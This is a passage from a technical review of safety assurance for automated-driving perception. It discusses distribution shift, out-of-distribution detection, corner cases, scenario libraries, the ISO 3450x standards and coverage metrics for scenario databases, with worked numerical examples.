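In a covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. At night, for example, dark images become much more common, but the correct label for a person in a dark image is still "person". Hodge and colleagues also describe a label shift, in which p(y) changes while p(x|y), the appearance of each class, stays the same. The extreme case is a new class, which had probability zero in the training data. A detector cannot correctly name an object whose class is not on its list. In a concept shift, p(x) stays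 the same but p(y|x) changes. This would happen if a country changed its law so that drivers had to stop for a signal that used to mean "slow down".

Hodge and colleagues list several causes of distribution shift, including blurred cameras, fog heavier than the designers anticipated, and cars imported from the US to the UK. A blurred camera may well be a fault under ISO 26262, although it affects the network much as fog does. A shift can also exist at launch, before anything on the road has changed. Abrecht and colleagues warn that training data from a different camera or a simulator may not match data from the vehicle's own sensors.

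The input distribution can shift even when every image is of a familiar kind. Suppose 5% of the training and test frames show rain, and the network errs on 4% of rainy frames and 1% of dry ones. Its overall error rate is 1.15%. In a city where 60% of frames show rain, the rate rises to 2.8%, even though the network has learned from thousands of similar frames. Developers can correct their estimate of the error rate by reweighting the test results by weather, but reweighting can't account for an object that appears in none of the test frames.

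### The world, the ODD and the model

Hodge and colleagues draw the problem as nested regions. The largest, W, is everything the system could meet. W contains C, the ODD, and C contains M, the part of the ODD that the model has learned to represent. M has holes, labelled B, where training fell short.

A traffic-sign detector for the European market illustrates the regions. A Chinese sign lies outside C. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images may lie in C but outside M, because the network had too little data to learn it. A sign falls into B if the developers chose training settings that gave the best overall score but left that sign unlearned. For a car meant to drive anywhere, C and W are the same, so its developers cannot exclude any input as outside the ODD.

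Hodge and colleagues call both B and the part of C outside M out-of-distribution with respect to the model. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for inputs inside the ODD but unlike the training data, and calls a mistake on a familiar input an in-distribution error. The narrower usage is more helpful here because unfamiliar inputs and in-distribution errors need different remedies. Developers can look for missing kinds of data by examining the dataset, but they can find in-distribution errors only by running the network.

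Whether an input is inside the ODD and whether it is familiar to the model are separate questions. The table shows the answers to both for a car designed for European motorways in dry daylight, with a detector trained on motorway and city images.

| | Familiar to the model | Unfamiliar to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | An upright lorry in the next lane | A lorry on its side across the lane |
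| Outside the ODD | A city street with pedestrians | An unpaved mountain pass in a snowstorm |

The detector may recognise every pedestrian on the city street, but the safety case doesn't apply there because the engineers designed and tested the planner for motorways. Familiar inputs outside the design domain are common in practice. Dario and colleagues examined a public dataset of 12,212 synthetic images for training runway detectors and found that only 7,868, about 64%, lay inside the ODD they had defined for a landing system. They checked only the aircraft's position and angles, because the dataset had no weather records. They removed the images outside the ODD before training. A network trained on the full set would have been familiar with many approaches outside the landing system's ODD.

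### Rare inputs, corner cases, triggering conditions and attacks

An input is rare if it seldom occurs on the road. Wheelchair users are rarer than walking pedestrians, but a developer can collect 20,000 images of them, and the network may then handle them well. Abrecht and colleagues note that a rare case isn't always difficult, even if the network never saw it during development. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) separates OOD inputs from outliers for a similar reason. An outlier differs greatly from other data points, but it may come from a sparse part of the training distribution.

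EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses "outlier" differently, for data outside the range of at least one parameter of the operational design domain (ODD). It defines a novelty as data that is inside the ODD as written but that a better description would have excluded. Rewriting the ODD in this way does little for a driverless car, which would still come across overturned vehicles even if its ODD excluded them.

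BSI's *Edge case* (2022), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, defines an edge case as having one rare but plausible parameter value and a corner case as combining several. An overturned lorry is an edge case by this definition, and an overturned lorry against a low sun is a corner case if a low sun is also rare. BSI's first version, from January 2020, required an edge case to challenge the system's capabilities. The current version drops that requirement, so an edge case can be easy for the car to handle.

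A triggering condition, by contrast, has to cause a dangerous reaction in a particular system. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show that whether an input does this depends only loosely on how unfamiliar it is. They brightened small photographs of animals and vehicles in steps and recorded how often a network classified them correctly. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness rose. The network therefore misclassified some familiar images and correctly classified more than a third of the most distorted ones. There is also no obvious step at which the images become out-of-distribution.

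Guérin and colleagues therefore propose to judge a monitor by whether it catches the model's mistakes. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here Ω(x) is the true answer. This definition needs no notion of similarity, but it is specific to one network, and nobody can apply it to a new input without knowing the true answer.

Deliberately manipulated inputs form a separate group. In what EASA calls an evasion attack, someone makes a small change to the input that causes a large change in the output, for instance by projecting an image onto a runway so that a landing assistant reports an object there. The altered scene may look almost ordinary to a person. Driving records can show how often snow covers a sign, but a safety claim can't rely on them to estimate how often attacks will occur, because an attacker chooses the time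 and place and can repeat whatever works.

### Four hard examples

A delivery van has a life-size photograph of a cyclist on its rear doors. The detector was trained on vans and cyclists, but not on this combination. The camera-based detector may report a cyclist just ahead, while the lidar measures a flat surface. If the van is moving, an automated car behind it will probably just keep its distance. If the van is parked at the kerb, the car might brake hard for a cyclist who isn't there. Nobody printed the photograph to deceive a car, so it isn't an attack, but an attacker could use the same picture.

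A person crossing the road in an inflatable dinosaur costume still belongs to the detector's "pedestrian" class, but their appearance is new, so the detector may miss them or label them as an object. Such costumes are rare over a year but may be common in one town on the day of its carnival, so an annual average would understate the risk on that day.

The third example is a new kind of scooter. Abrecht and colleagues name fashion and new technology among the causes of shift over time. Suppose the scooter goes on sale in March, when it appears in one frame in 100,000, and by August it appears in one frame in 500. It is then common on the road but still out-of-distribution for a network trained in February. Retraining on enough examples makes the scooter familiar without any change to the scooter itself, because familiarity depends on the model as well as the object.

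If the ODD excludes snowfall, the car shouldn't be driving during a snowstorm. But a stop sign may still be covered in snow the next morning, when the road is dry, the sky is clear and the scene meets every condition in the ODD. A developer in Norway might have thousands of images of such signs, so the input would be familiar, but the sign would still be unreadable. If the snow hides the sign's shape as well as its lettering, the camera image doesn't contain enough information to identify it. More training images would not help, but a map that records the sign might. Abrecht and colleagues observe that a single type of sensor cannot learn to handle some hard cases, such as a pedestrian who is mostly hidden.

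### Unlike the training data in what respect?

Every new camera image differs from every training image in its pixels, so "unlike the training data" means little until someone chooses which properties to compare. These properties are called features, and the space of their possible values is the feature space.

One strict test is whether a new image lies in the convex hull of the training set, meaning that some weighted average of training images reproduces it exactly. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that new images almost never pass this test. It cites a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the number of earlier points exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d. For d = 100 that is roughly 11 trillion points, and a small colour image has 150,528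 values.

Reducing each image to features doesn't necessarily bring test images inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues randomly selected from the 512 features that a trained network computes for each image. With 10 features, 90% of the test images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, were inside the hull, but this fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) compressed a network's internal activity into a space of few dimensions and found that most test images lay inside the hull in that space. He also concludes that being inside the hull doesn't seem to be the relevant criterion, which is plausible because networks perform well on many images outside it.

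A softer test calls an input unfamiliar if training data is sparse around it, meaning that the probability density there is low. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that this too depends on the choice of coordinates, even if the density is known perfectly. If an invertible function f changes the coordinates, the new density is the old one divided by the factor by which f stretches the space at that point:

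p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det f′(x)|

Suppose a dataset contains pedestrians spread evenly between 10 and 100 metres away, so their density is the same at every distance in that range. A developer might instead describe each pedestrian by height in the image, which is inversely proportional to distance. The density over image height is then 100 times lower for pedestrians at 10 metres than for those at 100 metres, so the nearest pedestrians look like outliers.

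Developers also cannot rely on the features a network learns for its own task to detect unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to separate dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped heavily. A detector using those features achieved an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5.

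Features chosen by hand also miss some unusual inputs. Dario and colleagues summarise each image by its brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edges. These features may reveal fog or a failing camera, but an overturned lorry at dawn could have ordinary values for all four. In a safety case, the claim that a scene is in-distribution is therefore incomplete unless the developers name the dataset, the features and the threshold.

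### A definition of corner cases based on data

Earlier research on automated driving classified corner cases by example, ranging from pixel errors, weather changes and unknown objects to unusual scenes and whole scenarios. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) object that such lists do not account for the network's training data. For example, one earlier paper treats a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler were selling automated systems that worked only in traffic jams.

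Their alternative is that a new input x with label y is a corner case if its probability under the training data is close to zero:

P(x, y) ≈ 0

They distinguish semantic from covariate corner cases. A semantic corner case is a new object in an otherwise normal-looking scene, such as the overturned lorry. A covariate corner case, such as fog, changes the whole image but not the kinds of object in it. A known object in an unusual place, such as the cyclist on the van, is a corner case only for a model that depends on location.

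The definition correctly makes a corner case relative to a dataset, but its details are less convincing. It requires the label of a semantic corner case to have almost zero probability, which excludes the person in the costume, even though the accompanying text includes new variants of known classes. It also requires the new object to be improbable while the whole image is not, which is impossible if taken literally, because an image cannot be more probable than one of its parts. The requirement makes sense only if "the whole image" means some coarse summary, which again requires choosing features. Schmidt and colleagues add that data stops being a corner case once it is in the training set. This seems too optimistic, because Hodge and colleagues' rare sign appears in a few training images but remains unlearned.

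Schmidt and colleagues ran their main experiment on networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes without bad weather. They averaged the network's internal features for each training image into a short summary, fitted a probability model to the summaries, and flagged new images whose summaries had low density under that model. The AUROC was 99.89% on real images of fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset, 99.78% on Indian roads, and 99.07% on Cityscapes with added rain, but only 84.50% on Cityscapes with added fog. A simpler method, averaging the network's uncertainty over all pixels, did far worse. With one network, its AUROC on the Indian images was 9.51%, which means it usually gave unfamiliar images lower uncertainty than familiar ones.

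The near-perfect scores may partly result from detecting a different camera. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that camera differences are the likely reason the rain images were slightly harder to detect than images from the other datasets.

They examined fog more closely by varying its density. The last two columns give the accuracy of two networks, U3HS and P2F, measured by how well the regions each network marked overlapped the correct ones.

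| Fog density | AUROC of the detector | False positive rate at 95% true positives | Overlap, P2F | Overlap, U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 67.81% | 84.25% | 75.79% | 58.81% |
| 0.01 | 87.21% | 44.82% | 73.64% | 56.18% |
| 0.02 | 98.50% | 6.96% | 68.49% | 51.89% |

The fog that was hardest to detect also reduced average overlap the least, which is encouraging. However, this trend rests on only three fog levels, and an average can hide the loss of one distant pedestrian. Schmidt and colleagues also argue that light fog is hard to detect because it isn't really a corner case. This makes the definition of a corner case difficult to test, since any missed input could be explained the same way.

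These numbers are for changes to the whole image. For new objects, the type of corner case that includes the lorry, Schmidt and colleagues mainly show example pictures in which the networks pick out a frisbee and a bear, and refer to earlier papers for measurements. They did test small obstacles on the road with added fog. In the densest fog, the false positive rate of U3HS rose from 26.1% to 40.8%, while that of P2F barely changed, from 16.8% to 17.6%. Combining two kinds of unfamiliarity can therefore affect some networks much more than others.

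### Which notions a safety claim needs

A typical safety claim is that a car's rate of dangerous behaviour stays below some limit inside its operational design domain (ODD). The ODD sets the scope of the claim, but the claim also needs an account of which inputs cause dangerous behaviour and how often they occur. It doesn't need the term "corner case", which is more useful for choosing tests.

The notion of an OOD input is useful for organising the evidence. Suppose the developers divide all inputs inside the ODD into familiar ones, F, and unfamiliar ones, U. The overall rate of dangerous errors is then:

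P(error) = P(F) P(error | F) + P(U) P(error | U)

If one input in a thousand is unfamiliar and the network makes a dangerous error on 40% of those, they add 0.04 percentage points to the overall dangerous-error rate. If it makes a dangerous error on 0.01% of familiar inputs, those add about 0.01 points. The unfamiliar inputs then account for four fifths of the dangerous errors. An ordinary test set estimates only P(error | F), the error rate on familiar inputs, so the developers need other evidence for P(U), the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, and P(error | U), the error rate on them.

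Where the developers draw the line between F and U affects the quality of their evidence but not the total. If they draw it by brightness and number of edges, the overturned lorry may count as familiar, and they would then apply an error rate measured on test frames that contain no overturned lorries.

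## Scenarios and scenario libraries

Scenario-based testing evaluates an automated car in selected situations, which developers keep in a scenario library. It replaces most of the driving that would be needed to show from crash statistics that the car is safe. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) cites an estimate that this would take about 11 billion miles, and developers would have to repeat the driving whenever they changed the system.

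### Scenes, scenarios and categories

A scene is a snapshot of the surroundings, including the road, the objects on it and the relations between them. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, a definition that *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) adopts from earlier work. For example, a photograph of a lorry lying 120 metres ahead of a car shows a scene. The scenario also includes the car's approach and the lorry driver walking back along the road to warn traffic.

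*Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2020) uses "scenario" only for descriptions with numbers and "scenario category" for descriptions in words, such as "another car cuts in". Categories can overlap. If the car ahead swerves out of the lane and reveals an overturned lorry, the scenario belongs to both "stationary obstacle in lane" and "vehicle ahead leaves the lane". One category can also include another, as "stationary obstacle" includes "stationary vehicle". Engineers therefore attach tags to each scenario and search the library by combinations of tags.

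### From a sentence to a runnable test

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) defined the three levels of detail at which engineers usually write a scenario. A functional scenario describes the situation in words from an agreed vocabulary, much as a scenario category does, so that experts can discuss it. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range, sometimes with a probability distribution. It can also include conditions that link parameters. For example, "a car follows a truck" becomes two positions along the lane, with the condition that the truck is ahead of the car. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a single value. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) describes a fourth, abstract level between the functional and the logical, which is still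 qualitative but can be read by a computer.

Many engineers decide which parameters to include by using the six-layer model from PEGASUS, a German research project on automated motorway driving. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) refined the model and extended it to cities. The table applies the model to the functional scenario "the car drives along a motorway and a stationary obstacle blocks its lane". The ranges and values are illustrative.

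| Layer | Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Road and traffic guidance | Curve radius | 500 m to straight | Straight |
| 2. Roadside structures | Barrier | Guardrail or none | Guardrail |
| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks | Present or absent | Absent |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Speed of the car | 80–110 km/h | 110 km/h |
| | Width of the obstacle | 0.5–10 m | 7 m |
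| | Distance to the obstacle at the start | 60–250 m | 120 m |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Height of the sun | 0–60° | 5° |
| | Rain | 0–10 mm/h | 0 mm/h |
| 6. Digital information | Warning message to the car | Sent or not sent | Not sent |

An obstacle's layer isn't always obvious. Scholtes and colleagues put a tree growing beside the road in layer 2, a falling tree in layer 4, and a tree lying on the road in layer 3. Vehicles belong in layer 4 even when parked, because they can move, so an overturned lorry presumably does too. An engineer who searched only layer 4 for stationary obstacles would find the lorry but miss a fallen tree of the same size.

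The model also leaves out anything that depends on a particular vehicle or viewpoint. Scholtes and colleagues exclude the coefficient of friction because it depends on the tyre as well as the road, and occlusion, where one object hides another, because it depends on the observer's position. Engineers can calculate both afterwards from other entries.

Menzel and colleagues turn a concrete scenario into a test case by adding the expected behaviour and the test equipment. Suppose the car in the table must stop at least 2 metres short of the obstacle. Braking takes about 65 metres, which leaves 53 metres, or 1.7 seconds, to detect the obstacle and start braking. If the obstacle were 60 metres away at the start, the car could not stop in time at that speed. The engineers would have to exclude this combination or change the pass criterion, for example to how much the car slows before impact.

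The last step is to write the scenario in a format a simulator can read. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) describes two standard formats, OpenDRIVE for the road and OpenSCENARIO for the traffic and its movements. The simulator loads both files, lets the driving software control the car and records whether the car stops. On a test track, engineers can stage the same situation with a dummy obstacle.

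### Filling a library

Developers can extract scenarios from recorded traffic with software that turns the recordings into tracks of moving objects, finds events such as a lane change, and stores each event's parameters. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) does this for recordings made from a car, using graphs whose nodes are objects and whose links are relations between them. Continuous recordings also show how often each category of scenario occurs, which developers need in order to estimate risk.

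An extracted scenario can contain only what the recording and its processing captured. If the software that labels the recordings misses an overturned lorry, the lorry never enters the library as an obstacle. Details of light and weather are also easily lost. Scholtes and colleagues applied their model to drone footage of a junction. For layer 5, they could establish little beyond a dry road, good visibility and the presence of shadows.

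Crash records contain more of the situations that hurt people. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) combines ten years of US crash data with over 34 million miles of recorded everyday driving, which supplies scenario frequencies and a benchmark of human performance. *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021) suggests that everyday driving data may be better for broad coverage and crash data better for finding scenarios in which a system fails. However, the recorded crashes mostly involve human drivers, so they may not include situations that people handle easily but a neural network does not, such as detecting a pale lorry.

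Experts can add situations that are in neither source. The French transport directorate DGITM (2025) held workshops where participants came up with scenarios that were not on existing lists. It recommends combining characteristics in a fixed order, for example starting with the two vehicles in a conflict and then varying the road around them.

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association combines road layout, the car's own manoeuvre, and the position and movement of another vehicle to get 58 feasible functional scenarios: 16 on ordinary stretches of road, 12 where lanes merge, 12 where they branch and 18 at junctions. Its pedestrian list has eight scenarios. Away from junctions, the car either goes straight or changes lanes, and at junctions it either goes straight or turns. In each of these four cases, the pedestrian is either already in the car's path or moving into it.

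Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, combine the PEGASUS layers with a list of 21 behaviours, eight for motorways, eight for cities and five for freight hubs. They write a family of scenarios as:

S(b, ω) = b ⊗ ω, with ω ∈ Ω₁ × … × Ω₆

Here b is a behaviour, such as changing lanes, and ω gives values for the parameters of each layer. The symbol ⊗ means that engineers adapt the behaviour's starting conditions and pass criteria to those values. In the worked example, a car must change lanes on a three-lane motorway at night in the rain, while another vehicle cuts into the target lane with 1.5 seconds to a collision. The required safety margin is 20% larger than usual because of the conditions, though this figure is only illustrative.

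This method produces a test with a pass criterion, whereas an ODD lists only conditions. The method helps less with perception. Some of the behaviours, probably including "emergency braking response", start when the car detects an object or event. If the network misses the lorry, that behaviour never starts. Engineers could test the braking software by giving it a correct list of objects, and it would pass even though the network had not been tested.

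After defining a logical scenario, engineers still have to choose values for its parameters. The obstacle scenario in the table has six continuous parameters. Trying ten values of each gives a million concrete scenarios, which at 30 seconds each amount to almost a year of simulated driving. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that such a grid can also miss scenarios between its points that are more critical than any it contains.

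Many developers use a search algorithm to choose the parameter values for simulated scenarios. It runs a few simulations, measures how close each came to a collision, and chooses the next values to make the outcome worse. A search might find that the car brakes in time at 80 and at 110 km/h but brakes late at 97 km/h on a slight bend. The critical values depend on the system under test, so a competitor with different sensors has to repeat the search. A search also doesn't show how often the failures it finds would occur on the road, and it can vary only the parameters that someone has listed.

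### Comparing real libraries

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) names four scenario databases, but doesn't give their sizes: Safety Pool, StreetWise, ADScene and scenario.center. StreetWise belongs to TNO, the Dutch research organisation where Op den Camp and de Gelder work. According to *scenario.center* (2024), the database of that name is publicly available and built from real-world data.

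Op den Camp and de Gelder report that organisations usually collect scenarios from one region or country and store them in their own formats. The European research project SUNRISE has built a common interface for searching several databases at once. Its successor, SYNERGIES, is adding measures of how well the selected scenarios represent a given ODD.

Other collections do have published sizes. *ScenarioNet* (2023) describes an open-source platform that converts driving datasets into a common format and can also generate scenarios artificially. The table compares two of its databases with the Japanese list.

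| Collection | Source | Size | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScenarioNet, Waymo database | Over 500 hours of recorded driving | Over 70,000 scenarios of 20 seconds, before filtering | Open-source platform |
| ScenarioNet, generated database | A simulator's random road and traffic generator | 50,000 scenarios | Open-source platform |
| Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association | Expert analysis, checked against crash data | 58 functional scenarios for general vehicles and 8 for pedestrians | Published document |

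These sizes are not comparable, because a single functional scenario can produce any number of concrete ones. Cutting the same recordings into 10-second pieces would double the count without adding any new traffic. The contents are more informative. ScenarioNet's Waymo database contains no traffic cones or barriers, while every scenario in another of its databases, recorded in Boston, contains them. A developer who used only the Waymo database would not be able to test with a cone in the lane, despite having tens of thousands of scenarios.

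### The ISO 3450x standards

ISO publishes a series of standards on test scenarios for automated driving. ISO 34501 defines the vocabulary, and ISO 34502 describes the overall process of evaluating safety with scenarios. ISO 34503 covers how to specify an ODD, ISO 34504 how to categorise scenarios with tags, and ISO 34505 how to evaluate scenarios and generate test cases from them.

ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), applies to motorways and similar limited-access roads. Developers first set test objectives, such as a maximum rate at which perception may pass wrongly perceived objects to the control software. They then look for risk factors (conditions that make harm more likely or more severe). A scenario with at least one risk factor is a "critical scenario". Developers derive concrete tests from the critical scenarios, assign each test to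 simulation, a test track or the road, and evaluate the results.

ISO 34502 groups critical scenarios by whether the difficulty lies in traffic, perception or vehicle control. For perception, the analysis considers only general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view. ISO states that the limits of a machine-learning algorithm in classifying a detected object "are neglected" at this stage, and leaves them to a separate analysis of the system itself under ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. ISO does this so that the analysis doesn't depend on one manufacturer's software and can serve regulators and be reused for other cars. But the resulting catalogue is least specific about learned perception, which is where the overturned lorry causes trouble.

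The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association develops a similar physical approach in much more detail. For each type of sensor, it draws up a matrix. The rows are causes of disturbance, such as dirt on the sensor, fog or the colour of an object, and the columns are the mechanisms by which they disturb the sensor, such as low contrast. It treats causes in the same column as interchangeable because they share a mechanism, so engineers can test just one of them, provided that its range is at least as severe as anything expected in the ODD.

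This is a sensible way to reduce the number of tests for physical effects. If fog and blown sand both reduce contrast, a test with dense enough fog may well cover the sand too. But the camera matrix also has a column headed "Not in learning data", and its rows include fallen objects such as cardboard boxes, tyres, blue tarpaulins and carpets. Two objects missing from the training data need not share any mechanism. A network that stops for an unfamiliar carpet may still miss an overturned lorry, and there is no scale for ranking the two tests by severity. The worked camera examples in the association's annex cover occlusion, low contrast and overexposure.

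### What a scenario description leaves out

The concrete scenario in the first table has a value for every parameter, but many images fit it. The lorry could be white or dark green, clean or muddy, with a smooth roof or a wrinkled tarpaulin. The sky behind it could be pale or orange. The camera could be adjusting its exposure after a tunnel, and its sensor noise differs in every frame. These differences can determine whether the network detects the lorry, even though they don't matter to a planner that works from a list of objects.

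Scholtes and colleagues, who work on scenario descriptions, write that testing perception would require more detail on object materials, reflections and contamination. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that the layer models do not explicitly cover, for example, surface materials that change radar reflections. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) keeps the six layers and adds a separate level for the sensor's specifications. Existing standards offer no suitable parameters for some triggering conditions, and *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) leaves defining these parameters to future work.

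Some scenario languages can describe part of a scene's appearance. *Scenic* (2020) presents one that lets engineers set the time of day and the weather. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network on 4,000 images generated from four scenarios. They then tested it on two sets of images from the same scenarios, one set at noon in sun and the other at midnight in rain. The network did better on the sunny images. A test score for a scenario is therefore hard to interpret unless the scenario's description includes the lighting and weather.

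Adding parameters helps when engineers can name them and vary them by degree, such as the height of the sun. This is harder with texture. Engineers can sample speeds between 80 and 110 km/h and be fairly confident about the speeds in between, but no comparable range contains every possible pattern on the side of a lorry.

### The argument in four premises

A developer who uses a scenario library to claim that a car is safe throughout its ODD relies on four premises:

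1. The library covers the ODD.
2. The car behaves alike in all the scenarios of a category, so the tested ones can stand for the rest.
3. The test renderings, whether simulated or staged on a track, affect the network as the real scenes would.
4. The situations that the library omits carry little risk.

If all four hold, the developer can calculate the risk from the test results. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe the calculation as combining, over all scenarios in the ODD, how often each occurs, how likely a crash is and how bad it would be. In symbols:

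R = Σ_c λ_c · E_c[P(crash | θ) × S(θ)]

Here λ_c is how often scenario category c occurs per hour of driving, θ is the set of parameter values, and S(θ) is the severity of a crash. E_c is the average over the parameter values as they occur on the road. Suppose a car meets a stationary obstacle in its lane once every 500 hours and hits it in one of every 10,000 simulated encounters. That category contributes one crash per 5 million hours. Categories can overlap, so the developer must count each encounter only once.

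Proponents have good reasons for each premise. On coverage, the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association argues that weather and traffic can disturb a car in only a finite number of ways, because sensors, vehicle paths and tyres obey known physical principles. Rain, for example, matters because it weakens sensor signals and reduces grip, so engineers need to cover those two effects, not every kind of rain. The association accepts that weather and traffic combine in endless ways and that no amount of recorded data guarantees a complete library. It checked its traffic scenarios against crash data from Germany, the United States and Japan. Shared databases can add situations that one country's recordings lack.

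The second premise is plausible for much of driving. Braking for an obstacle 100 metres away is much like braking for one 101 metres away, and a search algorithm can look for the exceptions. On the third premise, Op den Camp and de Gelder say that test results count as evidence only if developers have validated the simulation tools and sensor models. They also expect track and public-road tests to check and complement the simulations.

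Proponents defend the fourth premise by appealing to what society can reasonably demand. The United Nations safety principle for automated vehicles concerns injuries and deaths that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association defines preventable by the standard of a competent and careful human driver, and it excludes unforeseeable events from the evaluation. Developers should still collect such events after launch and use them to improve the system, so that fewer situations remain unforeseeable over time. The safety case can also use evidence from outside the scenario library. The United Nations' test method combines simulation, track tests and road tests with an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring of the cars in service.

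On this view, the library could have covered a lorry lying on its side at dawn with a general category for stationary obstacles, rather than a specific entry. The category needed to include widths up to that of a lorry and contrast as low as that of a pale roof against a pale sky. If the car stops in every test drawn from that category, proponents would expect it to stop for the lorry too.

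## Coverage and completeness of a scenario library

The first premise of the scenario-based argument, that the library covers the ODD, contains two claims, one about coverage and one about completeness. Coverage is the share of a stated list of situations or conditions that the library contains. Completeness is the degree to which that list includes everything that matters. If a developer lists four weather conditions and the library has scenarios for all four, coverage is 100%. If the ODD also allows fog and the list omits it, the list is incomplete, but coverage is still 100%.

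Researchers don't use "coverage" and "completeness" consistently. Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024), in *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*, treat coverage as a percentage and completeness as a yes-or-no question of whether the list captures all driving situations relevant to a given use. Other authors call data complete when no details are missing, such as a vehicle the recording missed. Under either definition, a library can have full coverage and still lack something important.

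### Counting tags, moments and road users

For libraries built from recorded driving, the most explicit formulas come from de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*. Their tag-based measure compares the library with the ODD. The developers choose a set C of scenario categories and a set L of tags for conditions in the ODD, for instance from ISO 34503 and 34504. They also choose n, the number of examples they want of each tag in each category:

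Coverage_tag(n) = (1 / (n · |L| · |C|)) · Σ_L Σ_C min(n, N(L, C))

Here |L| and |C| are the numbers of tags and categories, and N(L, C) is how many scenarios of category C carry tag L. Take a small library with two categories and three tags:

| Scenario category | Rain | Night | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Stationary obstacle in lane | 30 | 10 | 3 |

With n = 10, each cell counts for at most 10. The sum is 10 + 4 + 0 + 10 + 10 + 3 = 37 out of a possible 60, so coverage is about 62%. The 20 surplus obstacle scenarios in rain don't make up for the missing ones in fog.

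The developers can change this score without changing the library. If they set n = 1, five of the six cells are full and coverage is 83%. If they keep n = 10 but delete fog from the list, coverage rises to 34 out of 40, or 85%. Fog is the condition with the fewest scenarios, so deleting it raises coverage while making the list less complete.

The other measures compare the library with the recordings it came from. Time-based coverage is:

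Coverage_time(n) = (1 / (n · |T|)) · Σ_t min(n, M(t))

T is the set of all moments in the recording, and M(t) is the number of scenarios under way at moment t. With n = 1, the formula gives the share of moments that belong to at least one scenario. Actor-based coverage does the same for road users:

Coverage_actor = |A ∩ B| / |A|

A is the set of relevant road users, for example all those that came within 50 metres of the car, and B is the set of those that are part of at least one scenario. A fourth measure also checks whether each road user belongs to a scenario for the whole time it is relevant.

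De Gelder and colleagues tried the measures on highD, a public dataset of vehicle movements that drones filmed at six places on German motorways. They treated each vehicle in turn as the automated car, or "ego vehicle", and extracted over 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories, such as "cut-in in front of ego vehicle". With 18 tags, tag-based coverage was 100% at n = 10. The rarest combination of tag and category had 12 examples, and the most common had over 100,000.

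Time-based coverage was only about 75%. In the remaining quarter of the moments, there was either no other vehicle or none whose behaviour fitted a category. Adding an eleventh category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would bring coverage to 100% without any new data, because it would label the moments the other ten left out. De Gelder and colleagues acknowledge that full time-based coverage is easy to reach, since two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would be enough.

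Full actor-based coverage was harder to achieve. For vehicles ahead in the same lane, coverage was 100% within 10 metres but not within 15, because in a traffic jam the second vehicle ahead can be within 15 metres but isn't part of any scenario category. Coverage fell substantially when vehicles in neighbouring lanes were also counted as relevant.

Suppose a drone had filmed a car approaching the overturned lorry. The 18 tags describe vehicle type (car or truck), position, relative speed and movement. None describes orientation, colour or light, so the lorry could not lower tag-based coverage. It could not lower time-based coverage either. If the software detected the lorry, the scenario would probably count as "approaching slower vehicle". If the software missed it, the recording would count as "no leading vehicle" and be fully covered up to the moment of impact. Actor-based coverage could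 fall only if the software detected the lorry and no category fitted it. One such lorry among 100,000 vehicles would lower the score by 0.001 percentage points.

### Covering combinations of conditions

Tag-based coverage counts each tag separately. The small library above could contain 12 cut-ins in rain and 4 at night but none on a rainy night.

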